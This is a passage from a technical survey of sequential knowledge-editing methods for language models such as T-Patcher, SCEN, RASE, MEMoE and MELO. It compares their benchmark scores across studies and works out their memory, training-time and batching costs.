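Suppose the base model answers *c* questions correctly, and the edited model loses *l* of those correct answers and gains *g* new ones. SCEN's locality is then (*c* − *l*)/*c*, and the retain rate is (*c* − *l* + *g*)/*c*. On the same questions, the retain rate is therefore never lower than SCEN's locality, and the gap is *g*/*c*. This gap can be large when the base model knows little, because *c* is small and there are many wrong answers that an edit might correct by chance.

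BART-base is such a model, with a test accuracy of 23.1% before editing and about 21.9% after T-Patcher's long run. Suppose the patches corrected 5% of its wrong answers, or 3.8 in every 100 questions. The model must have lost about 5 of its original 23.1 correct answers per 100 questions, so SCEN's measure would give about 78%.

A figure of 5% is plausible because the patches accidentally corrected at least 17% of the mistakes in the edit stream, although the test questions resemble the edited ones less than the stream's questions do. T-Patcher's 0.948 on BART-base could therefore correspond to a locality above or below SCEN's 83.8% on Llama-2-7B.

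### T-Patcher against SCEN

Yao, He and colleagues avoided this problem by testing T-Patcher and SCEN on the same 200 zsRE edits with the same measures.

| Model | Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | T-Patcher | 94.0% | 87.9% | 62.9% |
| | SCEN | 100.0% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | T-Patcher | 92.5% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| | SCEN | 99.5% | 80.7% | 83.5% |

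On both models, more edits succeeded with SCEN than with T-Patcher, but T-Patcher recognized more rephrasings on the 13B model. The two differ most in locality. On the 7B model, T-Patcher spoiled 371 of the 1,000 answers that had been correct, more than twice as many as SCEN. Yao, He and colleagues attribute this to the number of neurons T-Patcher adds and to training each patch to recognize the question and correct the answer at the same time.

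The SCEN paper's explanation may be right, but its experiment doesn't test it. T-Patcher's locality depends heavily on its memory loss and on the saved queries it trains against, and the paper doesn't describe either for Llama-2. It also reports no T-Patcher results for 1,000 edits or for the biographies, so it doesn't show whether SCEN's advantage grows with the number of edits.

### T-Patcher and RASE on larger models

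Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested T-Patcher on three larger models with up to 10,000 edits. They used the settings in EasyEdit, a public toolkit from Yao and colleagues. Each cell below gives the percentages for reliability, generality and locality on zsRE, in that order.

| Edits with T-Patcher (2024) | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | GPT-J (6 billion) | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.4 / 36.8 / 97.5 | 94.7 / 93.3 / 90.9 | 86.4 / 84.0 / 86.3 |
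| 10 | 47.6 / 41.2 / 90.3 | 85.2 / 78.3 / 77.2 | 57.3 / 52.4 / 36.7 |
| 100 | 52.0 / 46.5 / 78.5 | 68.5 / 59.3 / 52.8 | 46.1 / 41.2 / 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 46.0 / 42.7 / 60.5 | 45.7 / 40.4 / 10.5 | 44.7 / 41.4 / 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 36.6 / 34.8 / 17.5 | 31.4 / 27.4 / 3.8 | 37.5 / 33.6 / 3.9 |

Locality falls steeply on all three models as edits accumulate. On GPT-J, a single edit changed about 9% of unrelated answers. If each edit changed an independent random 9%, only about 39% of the answers would stay unchanged after ten edits. In fact 77.2% did, which suggests that the patches often disturb the same answers. Even so, almost half of the unrelated answers had changed after 100 edits.

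On GPT-2 XL, most single edits failed but left other answers almost unchanged, so the patches were probably too weak. On Llama-2-7B, most single edits worked but did more damage to other answers. The same settings evidently don't suit both models.

RASE did much better than T-Patcher on the two GPT models. After 1,000 edits on GPT-J, RASE with ROME (R-ROME) had 91.6% reliability, 68.7% generality and 94.8% locality. On Llama-2-7B, where ROME's own edits often fail, R-ROME's locality (94.1%) was higher than T-Patcher's and its reliability (48.7%) was slightly higher, but its generality (36.5%) was lower.

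T-Patcher did worse on CounterFact than on zsRE. CounterFact's locality questions concern facts similar to the edited one. A single edit on Llama-2-7B left 86.3% of unrelated answers unchanged on zsRE but 38.9% on CounterFact. On GPT-J, the CounterFact figure was 13.9%, close to the 8.4% that Yao and colleagues found. These two results are not fully independent, because both groups used EasyEdit, and any fault or unsuitable setting in its version of T-Patcher would affect both.

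RASE also has trouble with closely related facts, though much less. After 1,000 edits on Llama-2-7B, R-ROME's locality was 87.9% on CounterFact and 69.0% on RippleEdits, a dataset that tests how an edit affects connected facts. T-Patcher scored 11.6% and 9.9%.

These results are hard to reconcile with Yao and colleagues' description of T-Patcher as generally stable under sequential editing. T-Patcher also performed much better in the original BART-base run.

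The stricter locality measure can't explain the difference, because Llama-2-7B lost its general abilities too. Before editing, it scored 38.9% on CommonsenseQA and 41.5% on MMLU. After 1,000 edits with T-Patcher, it scored 19.6% and 22.8%. Random guessing would score about 20% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, and 25% on MMLU, which has four.

This resembles the collapse of BART-base when Huang and colleagues removed the memory loss. One possible explanation is that the memory loss did little to stop the patches on Llama-2-7B from activating on unrelated questions. Measuring those activations would test this, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues don't report them.

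### The same method with different scores

The SCEN paper and the study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues both test T-Patcher, fine-tuning and GRACE on Llama-2-7B with zsRE. The two studies' scores differ so much that combining them would be misleading. Each cell again shows reliability, generality and locality.

| Method on Llama-2-7B | Yao, He and colleagues | Chen, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
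| T-Patcher | 94.0 / 87.9 / 62.9 (200 edits) | 46.1 / 41.2 / 9.7 (100 edits) |
| Fine-tuning, 1,000 edits | 92.1 / 87.3 / 38.7 | 14.7 / 12.6 / 2.7 |
| GRACE, 1,000 edits | 90.0 / 33.8 / 99.9 | 42.0 / 33.4 / 96.7 |

T-Patcher did far better in the first study, even with twice as many edits. The other two methods also had much higher reliability there, so a problem with T-Patcher alone can't explain the gap.

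The base model is a likely cause of the difference. Yao, He and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 zsRE questions, so it already gave short answers in the expected form. An edit only had to change which answer it gave. Chen, Zhang and colleagues appear to have edited the model as Meta released it, so an edit may also have had to teach it to answer briefly. The fine-tuning settings and the choice of locality questions probably also contributed.

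After 1,000 zsRE edits on Llama-2-7B, SCEN's reliability was 96.2% in one study and R-ROME's was 48.7% in the other, a gap of about 48 points. Both studies also tested GRACE, and its reliability differed between them by the same amount, so the gap is weak evidence that SCEN is more reliable than RASE.

### When half an answer counts

Some tests give credit for part of an answer. A common way to score zsRE is to check each token of the desired answer under teacher forcing and average the results. If the desired answer is "Windhoek", a model that would answer "Namibia" on its own still scores 50% if it can complete the word once the test supplies "Wind".

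Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, measured how much the scoring method matters. They tested MEMIT, a LoRA adapter, and two methods that put edits in the prompt, one of which first retrieved the relevant edits. The study didn't include T-Patcher, SCEN or RASE. They edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL in batches of 16 and scored the same edited models in several ways.

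With token-by-token scoring on zsRE, the unedited GPT-J scored 27.8%. When it had to write its own answer and was scored on whether the desired answer appeared in the first 20 tokens, its score fell to 6.6%. The same change lowered the four editors' scores on GPT-J by about 10 to 12 points, from 73–76% to 62–66%.

The editors' ranking sometimes changed too. On CounterFact, MEMIT came first of the four on both models when the test measured only whether the new answer had become more likely than the old one. It came last with token-by-token scoring and third when the models generated their own answers.

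Tests that let a model write freely also have a flaw, because the desired answer can appear by chance. In one example from Pohl and colleagues, the prompt was "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" and the desired answer was Rome. The model wrote about the Italian Parliament, then mentioned that De Gasperi was born in Rome, and the test counted this as correct. False matches became more common as the text grew longer.

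The independent results for T-Patcher and RASE are probably inflated by credit for partly correct answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues define an edit as a question the model gets wrong, so an unedited model should score zero on reliability. But their unedited Llama-2-7B averaged 27.3% across zsRE, CounterFact and RippleEdits, which suggests that the test gave credit for individual tokens. If so, T-Patcher's 44.7% and R-ROME's 48.7% on zsRE after 1,000 edits overstate the share of questions the model answers fully correctly.

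Teacher forcing is less of a problem for the developers' own zsRE results, because Huang et al. and Han et al. measure whether the whole answer is right. Teacher forcing then makes no difference if the model always outputs its top prediction and the test also checks that it stops at the end of the answer. The risk is even lower for FEVER, where the answer is a single label.

The SCEN paper doesn't state its scoring rule, but Yao, He and colleagues almost certainly counted each answer as either right or wrong. Every reliability score they report for 200 edits is a multiple of 0.5%, the value of one edit in 200. That would be very unlikely if the scores were averages over tokens. Their biography results are more doubtful, because perplexity also depends on giving the model the correct preceding text.

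Scoring whole answers doesn't show how the edits would work in ordinary conversation. The BART-base and SCEN experiments used models trained on zsRE and tested them with questions in the same style. A recent experiment with a different editor suggests that this could matter. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) edited LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. On the CounterFact and BAKE datasets, at least 97.6% of edits worked on the prompt used to make them.

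They also used QAEdit, a benchmark that asks natural questions and lets the model answer freely. Editing made only 32.5% of LLaDA-8B's previously wrong answers at least partly correct, and 44.6% of Dream-7B's. The datasets differ, so the free-form answers may not account for the whole drop, and diffusion models may respond to edits differently from Llama-2 or BART. Still, a reliability of 95% or more on zsRE is weak evidence that T-Patcher, SCEN or RASE would correct the same facts in a chat.

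## How much memory and computation does each further edit cost?

Every edit made with T-Patcher, SCEN or RASE adds an item to a store. The item takes up storage, and the editor has to train it. It may also add to the weights that the model uses for every token. The system has to compare later questions with the item to decide whether it applies. If the store is too large for the memory of the accelerator (the GPU or similar chip that runs the model), the system also has to move the chosen item into that memory before using it.

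*Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives general formulas for storage and selection time. If each of *t* edits adds an item of size *p*, storage is O(*t*·*p*), so it grows in proportion to both. The time to select an item, Sel(*t*), depends on how the system searches. Comparing the question with every item takes O(*t*) time. An approximate nearest-neighbor index is a data structure that skips most of these comparisons but occasionally misses the best match. It can reduce the time to about O(log *t*), so that doubling the number of items adds only a small constant amount of work.

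The three methods differ in what *p* is and in which of the other costs depend on *t*. As before, *d* is the hidden size and *h* the intermediate size of the feed-forward layer. *n* is the number of patches T-Patcher adds per edit, *M* the number of saved queries it starts with, and *e* the length of a RASE embedding.

| Cost | T-Patcher | SCEN | RASE with patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers stored after *t* edits | *t*·*n*(2*d* + 1) | *t*(*dh* + *h*) | *t*(5(2*d* + 1) + *e*) |
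| Extra weights used for each token | *t*·*n*(2*d* + 1) | None | 5(2*d* + 1), if an entry matches |
| Multiplications per training step for edit *t* | Fixed part + *n*·*d*(*M* + *n*(*t* − 1)) | Fixed part + *h*(*t* − 1) | Fixed part only |
| Multiplications to select an edit, per question | No separate step | *t*·*h* | *t*·*e*, after running an encoder |
| Numbers to move for an edited question | None | *dh* | 5(2*d* + 1) |

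These formulas follow from each method's design and leave out small items, such as RASE's stored text. They assume that T-Patcher's patches are always in the accelerator's memory and that the items SCEN and RASE store are not. The fixed part of the training computation is running and correcting the model on the edited example.

T-Patcher's store is small, but the model uses all of it for every token. SCEN's store is very large, but the model uses at most one expert from it, which replaces a matrix of the same size. RASE's items are as small as T-Patcher's and the model uses only one at a time, but RASE has to run a second network to find it.

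### Checking T-Patcher's growth

A patch has *d* key weights, *d* value weights and a bias, or 2*d* + 1 parameters. For BERT-base, *d* is 768, so each patch has 1,537 parameters, and the 998 patches from the long FEVER run have 1.53 million in total. That is 1.4% of BERT-base's 110 million parameters, which matches the growth Huang and colleagues report.

During training, the editor represents each entry of a patch's value as the product of two numbers, which would give the patch 3*d* + 1 numbers. Storing both factors would have enlarged BERT-base by 2.1%, more than the reported figure, so that figure must count only the products.

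On zsRE, BART-base reportedly grew by 4.5% of its 139 million parameters, or about 6.3 million. That is about 4,070 patches for 2,308 edits, or 1.8 per edit, so the limit of five patches rarely mattered and a typical wrong answer had only one or two wrong tokens.

The editor's saved queries also take up memory. At 32-bit precision (four bytes per number), 40,000 vectors of length 768 take up 123 MB, almost five times as much as all the patches from the long zsRE run (25 MB). Han and colleagues estimate about 120 MB for the same data. The queries are needed only to train new patches, so a copy of the model that only answers questions can run without them.

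T-Patcher grows linearly with the number of edits, because it adds at most five patches for each edit, however many came before. Yao, He and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that it can cause an "exponential increase in parameter space and computational overhead". In exponential growth, each new edit would add more than the last, in proportion to what the model already holds. SCEN also grows linearly, but each item it adds is far larger than a patch.

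### The same stores on Llama-2-7B

Neither the T-Patcher paper nor the SCEN paper reports the size of a store for Llama-2-7B, so the figures below are calculated from the formulas. They assume 16-bit precision (two bytes per number), at which the whole model takes up about 13.5 GB.

With a hidden size of 4,096, five simple patches have 5 × 8,193 = 40,965 numbers, which take up 82 KB. In Llama's gated feed-forward layer, a neuron of the same kind as the existing ones needs a second key, which makes it about 50% larger, so five gated patches take up 123 KB. A SCEN expert's 45 million weights take up 90 MB, and its indexing neuron adds only 22 KB. RASE with ROME (R-ROME) stores a vector of length 11,008, one of length 4,096 and the fact's embedding. If the embedding has 768 entries, as in the smaller version of RoBERTa, the three take up 32 KB.

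| Edits | T-Patcher, simple patches | T-Patcher, gated patches | SCEN | R-ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 KB | 123 KB | 90 MB | 32 KB |
| 1,000 | 82 MB | 123 MB | 90 GB | 32 MB |
| 10,000 | 0.8 GB | 1.2 GB | 900 GB | 0.3 GB |
| 100,000 | 8 GB | 12 GB | 9 TB | 3 GB |
| 500,000 | 41 GB | 61 GB | 45 TB | 16 GB |

RASE with patches (R-Patcher) would need about as much as T-Patcher, since a 768-entry embedding adds only 1.5 KB to each edit.

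On Llama-2-7B, SCEN's experts take up more memory than the model after 150 edits. T-Patcher, with simple patches, needs about 165,000 edits to add that much. Yao, He and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B, so at two bytes per weight their experts must have taken up about 90 GB, almost seven times as much as the model. An expert for Llama-2-13B has about 71 million weights, so 1,000 edits would take up about 142 GB.

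A single SCEN expert is about 1,100 times the size of five simple patches. Most of the expert may differ very little from the original matrix, so storing only the difference in a compact form, such as a LoRA adapter, could save memory. In *LadderEdit* (2026), 10,000 uncompressed LoRA adapters took up 101 GB, about a ninth of SCEN's projected size. Yao, He and colleagues name weight compression as future work.

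A few large hard disks could hold even the 45 TB in SCEN's last row. But the table covers only space. In tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, T-Patcher's locality on Llama-2-7B was already below 10% after 100 edits, so it becomes inaccurate long before it runs out of storage.

### What RASE stores

Han and colleagues report that 1,000 edits take up 300 MB with R-Patcher and 75 MB with R-ROME. Both figures are higher than the methods seem to need.

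For BERT-base and BART-base, R-Patcher's five neurons contain 7,685 numbers, or 31 KB at 32-bit precision, so 1,000 edits should take up about 31 MB. R-ROME's two vectors for GPT-2 XL take up 32 KB per edit, or 32 MB for 1,000 edits. If RASE also stores a 768-entry embedding for the fact and another for the edited question, this adds about 6 MB. The text adds only a few hundred bytes per edit. Both stores should therefore be a little under 40 MB, but one is reported at twice that size and the other at almost eight times.

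Han and colleagues don't break down the figures, so we can only guess at the cause. The software may save data left over from training. The Adam optimizer, for example, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, which would triple the 31 MB for R-Patcher's neurons to 92 MB. That still leaves most of the 300 MB unexplained. The software may also save a vector for every token of the stored texts instead of one for each text. The unexplained part is about 260 KB per edit, enough for some 85 vectors of 768 entries. The excess probably comes from the software, and a more careful implementation should avoid it.

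The comparison with other methods is also uneven. Han and colleagues compare R-ROME's 75 MB with about 160 MB of extra storage for plain ROME. The 160 MB is evidently the matrix C, which has 6,400 rows and columns for GPT-2 XL and takes up 164 MB. R-ROME uses the same matrix to compute its updates, so it needs that storage as well as its own 75 MB. On Llama-2-7B, C would have 121 million entries and take up 485 MB at 32-bit precision.

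Each further edit adds about 300 KB to RASE's store, however many entries there already are. At that rate, 1,000 edits take up 300 MB and 10,000 would take up 3 GB. Han and colleagues call the increase in memory "a fixed cost that does not increase with the number of edits", which is true of each further edit but not of the whole store. It is also nearly true of the memory needed to run the edited model, because RASE inserts one entry's patches at a time and removes them afterward. Only the list of embeddings that RASE searches gets longer. RASE also merges edits with very similar keys, so some edits add no new entry.

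RASE also uses two large encoders, whose size doesn't grow with the number of edits. If they are the smaller version of RoBERTa, each has about 125 million parameters and takes up 500 MB at 32-bit precision. RASE needs the sentence encoder for every question, but the fact encoder only when it adds an edit. The sentence encoder alone is larger than BERT-base, the fact-checking model it helps RASE correct, but it is small compared with Llama-2-7B.

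Memory growth that looks negligible over 1,000 edits can become significant over many more. *ROSE* (2026), which presents an editor for models that process images as well as text, describes the editor's memory use as growing "extremely slowly". Peak accelerator memory rose by about 224 MB between the first edit and the 1,000th, or roughly 0.2 MB per edit. At that rate, 500,000 edits would need another 112 GB.

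### Answering a question with a full store

T-Patcher's patches become part of the layer, so the model computes all of them for every token. Only one layer grows, so the effect on the whole model is small at first. On Llama-2-7B, 10,000 edits with five simple patches each would add 410 million weights, or 6% of the model.

The one direct measurement is of about this size. Chen, Zhang and colleagues timed several editors after 10,000 edits:

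| Editor | Time to answer | Compared with ROME |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, which changes existing weights | 0.0586 s | – |
| R-ROME | 0.0606 s | +3% |
| T-Patcher | 0.0615 s | +5% |
| GRACE | 0.0936 s | +60% |

ROME is a fair reference point because editing existing weights doesn't slow inference. A 5% slowdown after 10,000 edits doesn't support the claim in the first version of the SCEN paper that T-Patcher's inference is "very slow". Inference would become very slow with many more edits. At five simple patches per edit, 500,000 edits would add 20 billion weights, about three times as many as Llama-2-7B has.

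SCEN compares a question with every indexing neuron, but only at the question's last token. This takes 11 million multiplications with 1,000 edits and 5.5 billion with 500,000, slightly less than Llama-2-7B needs to process a single token. The 500,000 indexing neurons would take up 11 GB and need to stay in the accelerator's fast memory, because it has to read all of them for each question. RASE's embeddings are smaller, so 500,000 of them fit in 0.8 GB and searching them takes about 0.4 billion multiplications.

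GRACE searches its store for each token it predicts instead of once per question. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay to this lookup, which reduces how much work the accelerator can do in parallel. The number of searches can therefore matter more than the time each one takes.

Judging by these numbers, SCEN and RASE could probably search hundreds of thousands of edits without an approximate index. If such an index returned the best entry but missed the runner-up, RASE's gap test would overestimate the gap, and RASE might apply an edit that a full search would have rejected. SCEN needs only the highest activation, so it would be unaffected if the index missed some of the lower ones.

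T-Patcher has no separate search step to speed up. In principle, the model could use an index to find the few patches with high scores and skip the rest, though with GELU, skipping them would change the output slightly.

### How long does one edit take to train?

Published training times for T-Patcher differ widely. Huang and colleagues report 7.1 seconds per edit for BERT-base on FEVER and 18.9 seconds for BART-base on zsRE, using an Nvidia V100 GPU. Han and colleagues report that T-Patcher took two to three days for 1,000 edits on an A100, a newer and faster GPU. That is 173 to 259 seconds per edit, or 9 to 14 times the zsRE figure from Huang and colleagues.

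The next table gives the times in seconds per edit. Han and colleagues report most of theirs in days per 1,000 edits, converted here.

| Method | Huang and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Chen, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Patcher | 7.1 (FEVER), 18.9 (zsRE) | 173 to 259 | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning | – | 173 | 1.7 |
| ROME | – | Under 86 | 17.2 |
| RASE | – | About 50 (R-Patcher) | 17.3 (R-ROME) |

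Huang and colleagues' figure is consistent with the rest of their paper. They ran all 20 zsRE streams on eight V100s in about three hours, or about 24 GPU-hours for the base model's 2,766 mistakes. That is about 31 seconds per mistake, including answering questions and testing the results. If each edit had taken 173 seconds, the same runs would have taken more than 16 hours.

Han and colleagues attribute T-Patcher's slowness to the parameters it keeps adding, but the part of the formula that grows with *t* is still small at 1,000 edits. At 1.8 patches per edit, the last layer of BART-base would have about 1.6 times its original number of neurons, and the saved queries would have increased from 40,000 to fewer than 42,000. Neither change is nearly large enough to make an edit nine times slower. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also measured only 5.9 seconds per edit in a test with 10,000 edits.

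A more likely explanation is a difference in the experiments that affected other methods too. Fine-tuning adds no parameters, yet it took two days for 1,000 edits in Han and colleagues' test, about 100 times as long per edit as Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured. Several causes are possible, though none is confirmed:

- Han and colleagues may have timed T-Patcher on a larger model. They don't name the model for this comparison, but it includes ROME and MEMIT, which they tested on GPT-2 XL. That model has 11 times as many parameters as BART-base.
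- Their times may include testing the model between edits. Running thousands of test questions after every edit could easily take longer than the edit itself.
- Their version of T-Patcher may run the lower layers again at every training step instead of reusing their saved output.
- The number of training steps may differ. An editor that keeps training until the answer is right can spend a long time on a few stubborn mistakes.

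The 5.9-second figure may also be unrepresentative, because it comes from the experiments in which T-Patcher edited large models badly. Those experiments may have used fewer training steps or saved queries than the original ones, which would make training faster and could also make the edits worse.

Whether RASE is faster than T-Patcher depends on which measurements are used. In Han and colleagues' own experiment, R-Patcher takes 50 seconds per edit, which is at least three times as fast as T-Patcher. But that is more than twice as long as the times reported in T-Patcher's own paper, even though R-Patcher ran on a better GPU. In the third set of measurements, R-ROME is about three times slower than T-Patcher, because computing a ROME update takes 17 seconds with or without retrieval. RASE's design does guarantee that the time per edit stays roughly constant as the store grows, because it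 trains every edit on the original model.

Training time per edit can also stay roughly constant without text retrieval. *ROSE* stores its edits in added branches of the model and reports 1.3 to 1.7 seconds per edit from the first edit to the 1,000th.

### Training costs that grow with the store

The part of T-Patcher's training that grows is mostly the comparison of new patches with saved queries. When Huang and colleagues reduced the number of queries from 40,000 to 10,000, the time per edit fell from 7.1 to 4.7 seconds on FEVER and from 18.9 to 12.4 seconds on zsRE. If the time rises linearly with the number of queries, comparing patches with all 40,000 takes almost half the time of each edit, 3.2 seconds on FEVER and 8.7 on zsRE.

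At five patches per edit, 500,000 edits would add 2.5 million queries to the original 40,000, and the comparisons would take more than 60 times as long. The operator could prevent this by keeping the set of queries at a fixed size. This did little harm in the short zsRE runs, but nobody has tested it over very long ones.

Part of SCEN's training computation also grows with each edit, because each new indexing neuron trains against the questions of all earlier edits. Making *N* edits involves *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs of a neuron and an earlier question, so the total grows with the square of the number of edits. There are about 500,000 pairs for 1,000 edits and 125 billion for 500,000, and SCEN goes through them again at every training step.

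Each pair takes little computation if the editor saves the vectors of the earlier questions. These vectors stay valid, as T-Patcher's saved queries do, and each is the same size as an indexing neuron. At edit 500,000, one training step would then take 5.5 billion multiplications, a small fraction of a second on a modern GPU. If the editor instead reran every earlier question through the lower half of the model, each new edit would require 500,000 partial runs of Llama-2-7B. Yao, He and colleagues don't say which method they used, and they report no training times.

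Training the expert takes the same amount of computation for every edit. With Adam at 32-bit precision, it also takes about 720 MB of accelerator memory, which holds each of the 45 million weights along with its gradient and two running averages. The editor can discard everything except the trained weights afterward.

### Moving experts to the accelerator

SCEN keeps its trained experts in a local database and loads each one when a question activates it. An accelerator with 80 GB of memory could hold Llama-2-7B and at most about 740 experts, and fewer in practice because it also needs room for the text it is processing. With 1,000 edits, some experts must stay in the server's main memory or on disk.

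None of the three papers reports how long it takes to move an edit to the accelerator, so the figures here are rough estimates. If the connection to the accelerator carries 25 GB per second, moving a 90 MB expert takes 3.6 milliseconds. That is about half the time needed to generate one token with Llama-2-7B, because an accelerator that reads its own memory at 2,000 GB per second needs almost 7 milliseconds to read all the model's weights, which it has to do for each token. The expert is fetched only once per answer. Loading it from a disk that delivers 5 GB per second takes 18 milliseconds. Either delay is acceptable when the model answers one question at a time.

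SCEN can't start this transfer early, because it selects the expert only after the question has passed through all the lower layers. RASE can transfer the patches while the model is running those layers, but this saves little time, since 82 KB takes only a few thousandths of a millisecond to transfer, plus a short fixed delay.

### Why separate edits make batching harder

Servers usually run a large model on a batch of questions at once, because reading the weights from memory takes much longer than multiplying a single vector by them. The server reads each weight matrix once and applies it to every question in the batch, so 32 questions need one read of the matrix instead of 32.

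A batch of questions can share one read of a matrix only if every question uses the same matrix. With SCEN, questions that activate different experts need different versions of the down-projection matrix. In the worst case, a batch of 32 questions activates 32 experts, and the accelerator reads 2.9 GB for that layer instead of 90 MB. It also performs 32 small multiplications instead of one large one, which uses the hardware less efficiently. If all the experts are already in the accelerator's memory, the extra reading adds about a fifth to the 13.5 GB that it reads for each token. If they are all in main memory, moving them to the accelerator takes about 115 milliseconds, enough time to generate about 17 tokens for every question in the batch.

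Chen, Zhang and colleagues raise a similar objection to RASE and to MELO, a version of GRACE that stores LoRA adapters. Both have to change the feed-forward matrices separately for each question, so their memory use rises with batch size. If RASE's procedure is followed literally, the model is reset after each question, so questions that match different entries can't share a batch.

For RASE, the problem is mostly one of implementation. A ROME update only adds the term s(u)·r to the layer's output, so the whole batch can go through the original matrix together, and the system can then add a different small term for each question. R-Patcher's five neurons per entry can be handled the same way, and they take up only 2.6 MB for 32 different entries. SCEN can't do this, because an expert can differ from the original matrix in every weight.

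The practical effect depends on how many questions concern an edited fact. If one question in 20 does, a batch of 32 contains fewer than two such questions on average, and a server can use the original matrix for the rest. Corrections to popular facts would therefore add more load than the same number of corrections about obscure people. False matches also add to the load. In SCEN's own tests on Llama-2-13B, at least 30% of the unrelated questions activated an expert after 1,000 edits. At a rate of 30%, a batch of 32 unrelated questions would contain about ten false matches.

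T-Patcher has no difficulty with batches, since all questions pass through the same patches.

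## Can many edits share a few experts or a memory of fixed size?

T-Patcher, SCEN and RASE add parameters for every edit, so their stores keep growing. Several later methods instead train many edits into the same parameters. In the longest test, one extra weight matrix the size of a single SCEN expert held 15,000 edits, and most of them still worked at the end. But edits in a shared store interfere with each other, because training a new one changes weights that older ones rely on. Most of these methods also keep a small record of each edit or batch to recognize the questions it applies to.

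### Four experts beside a frozen layer

Wang and Li (2024), in *MEMoE*, place four experts beside one frozen feed-forward layer. For each token, a router scores the experts and picks the one with the highest score. The model then adds that expert's output to the layer's own:

output = FFN(q) + λ·g·E(q)

Here E is the chosen expert, g is its score and λ is a constant. The router's input is the token's vector and the average embedding of the names in the question. "What is the capital of Namibia?" and "Which city is Namibia's capital?" both contain "Namibia", so the router is more likely to send them to the same expert. With 30 edits at a time on Llama-2-7B, generality was 90.3% with the names, 80.5% with the token's vector alone and 77.1% when the whole sentence replaced the names.

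MEMoE stores nothing else for an edit, so its size is fixed. The table shows its results on zsRE with Llama-2-7B when Wang and Li trained the edits together and when they trained them in sequence.

| Edits | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 together | 100% | 90.1% | 100% |
| 100 together | 99.8% | 80.9% | 100% |
| 1,000 together | 99.3% | 75.7% | 100% |
| 1,000 in batches of 10 | 69.5% | 42.6% | 99.7% |

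Four experts can evidently hold 1,000 edits, since nearly all the edits worked when the experts learned them together. Training on the edits in sequence caused the losses. SCEN's results also fit this explanation, because although sharing failed there with only four edits per expert, the indexing neuron was probably the cause.

MEMoE's near-perfect locality is hard to explain, because the router always picks an expert, even for a question unrelated to any edit, and MEMoE has no rule for turning the experts off. Wang and Li credit the design, which freezes the original weights and adds experts beside them. But CaliNet also froze the original weights, as did T-Patcher when trained without its memory loss, and both badly damaged other answers.

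### Why the earlier edits fail

In *LEMoE*, the same two researchers looked for the cause. They edited Llama-2-7B with a four-expert adapter in 100 batches of ten edits, and tested each batch right after training on it and again at the end of the run. In the first test, almost every batch scored 100% for reliability. In the second, the average was about 60%, and some of the earliest batches scored close to zero.

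The router caused part of the problem. When all 1,000 edits were trained together, it sent most questions at test time to the expert that had learned them. After sequential training, it often sent them to a different one. An old edit can therefore fail either because its expert has changed or because the router no longer sends its question to that expert.

The order of the edits mattered too. Shuffling the same 1,000 edits changed reliability by more than 20 points. Results were better when the edits within a batch were similar and the batches differed from one another.

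LEMoE adds a new expert for each batch of edits and freezes the earlier ones. Each expert has a key vector. LEMoE averages the embeddings of the question's tokens, passes the average through a small network and picks the expert whose key has the highest dot product with the output. The keys of old experts stay fixed, but the small network keeps training, so LEMoE can still send an old question to a different expert than before.

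On Llama-2-7B, reliability fell from 80% after 1,000 edits to 70% after 3,000, and generality fell from 60% to 48%. These runs are an easier test of forgetting than the one with 100 batches. The researchers' hardware could hold only five experts, so they split the 1,000 edits into five batches of 200. They also grouped similar edits into the same batch, which raised both reliability and generality by four points. An operator who wants to correct mistakes as they appear can't group them in advance, and would have to wait for 200 mistakes before correcting any.

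LEMoE's memory still grows as edits accumulate, though one expert handles 200 edits. *LEMoE* acknowledges that tens of thousands of edits would require a lot of resources, and suggests pruning or merging similar experts.

### A slice of an adapter for each batch

*MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also gives each batch of edits its own parameters, but far fewer of them. For each batch, it reserves a few columns of B and the matching rows of A in a LoRA adapter BA. With two per batch, the first batch trains columns and rows 1 and 2, the second trains 3 and 4, and so on. Different batches can't overwrite each other, but all the edits within a batch (100 in the paper's example) share the same few columns and rows.

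To choose a slice, MELO saves a vector from an earlier layer for each edit and groups nearby vectors into clusters, each with a center and a radius. If a question's vector falls inside the nearest cluster, the model uses the slice belonging to the closest edit in that cluster. Otherwise it uses no slice and gives its original answer.

This index can lose edits even though their weights are intact. Suppose the vector for a new edit about Botswana lands at the edge of the Namibia cluster. The new edit has a different answer from the Namibia edit, so MELO shrinks the cluster, and any older edit left outside it drops out of the index. Yu and colleagues found that a larger starting radius gave fewer clusters but more of these conflicts, and so more forgotten edits.

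For 1,000 edits to T5-Small, a model with 60 million parameters, the reported total is about 123,000 extra weights, which includes only the slices. If each saved vector has T5-Small's hidden size of 512, the index holds another 512,000 numbers, about four times as many, and grows with every edit.

MELO scored 98% on edited zsRE questions and 97% on rephrasings with T5-Small, using a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers. It did much worse on Llama-2-7B in a later test by other researchers, with 64.6% reliability and 42.9% generality after 1,000 edits. The starting radius may be part of the reason. Yu and colleagues set it to 75 for T5-Small, 10 for T5-Large, and 1 for BERT and GPT-2 XL, so it evidently has to be chosen for each model.

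### Combining a fixed set of adapters

That later test comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ELDER*, who fix the number of adapters before editing begins. ELDER puts four LoRA adapters in each of six layers. In each layer, a router picks the two with the highest scores, s₁ and s₂, and the weight matrix W becomes

W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

There are six ways to choose two adapters out of four, so six layers allow 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. ELDER assigns each edit a random combination, shared by all phrasings of the fact, and adds a loss that trains the router to choose it. Removing this loss lowered generality on Llama-2-7B only slightly, from 90.2% to 87.2%.

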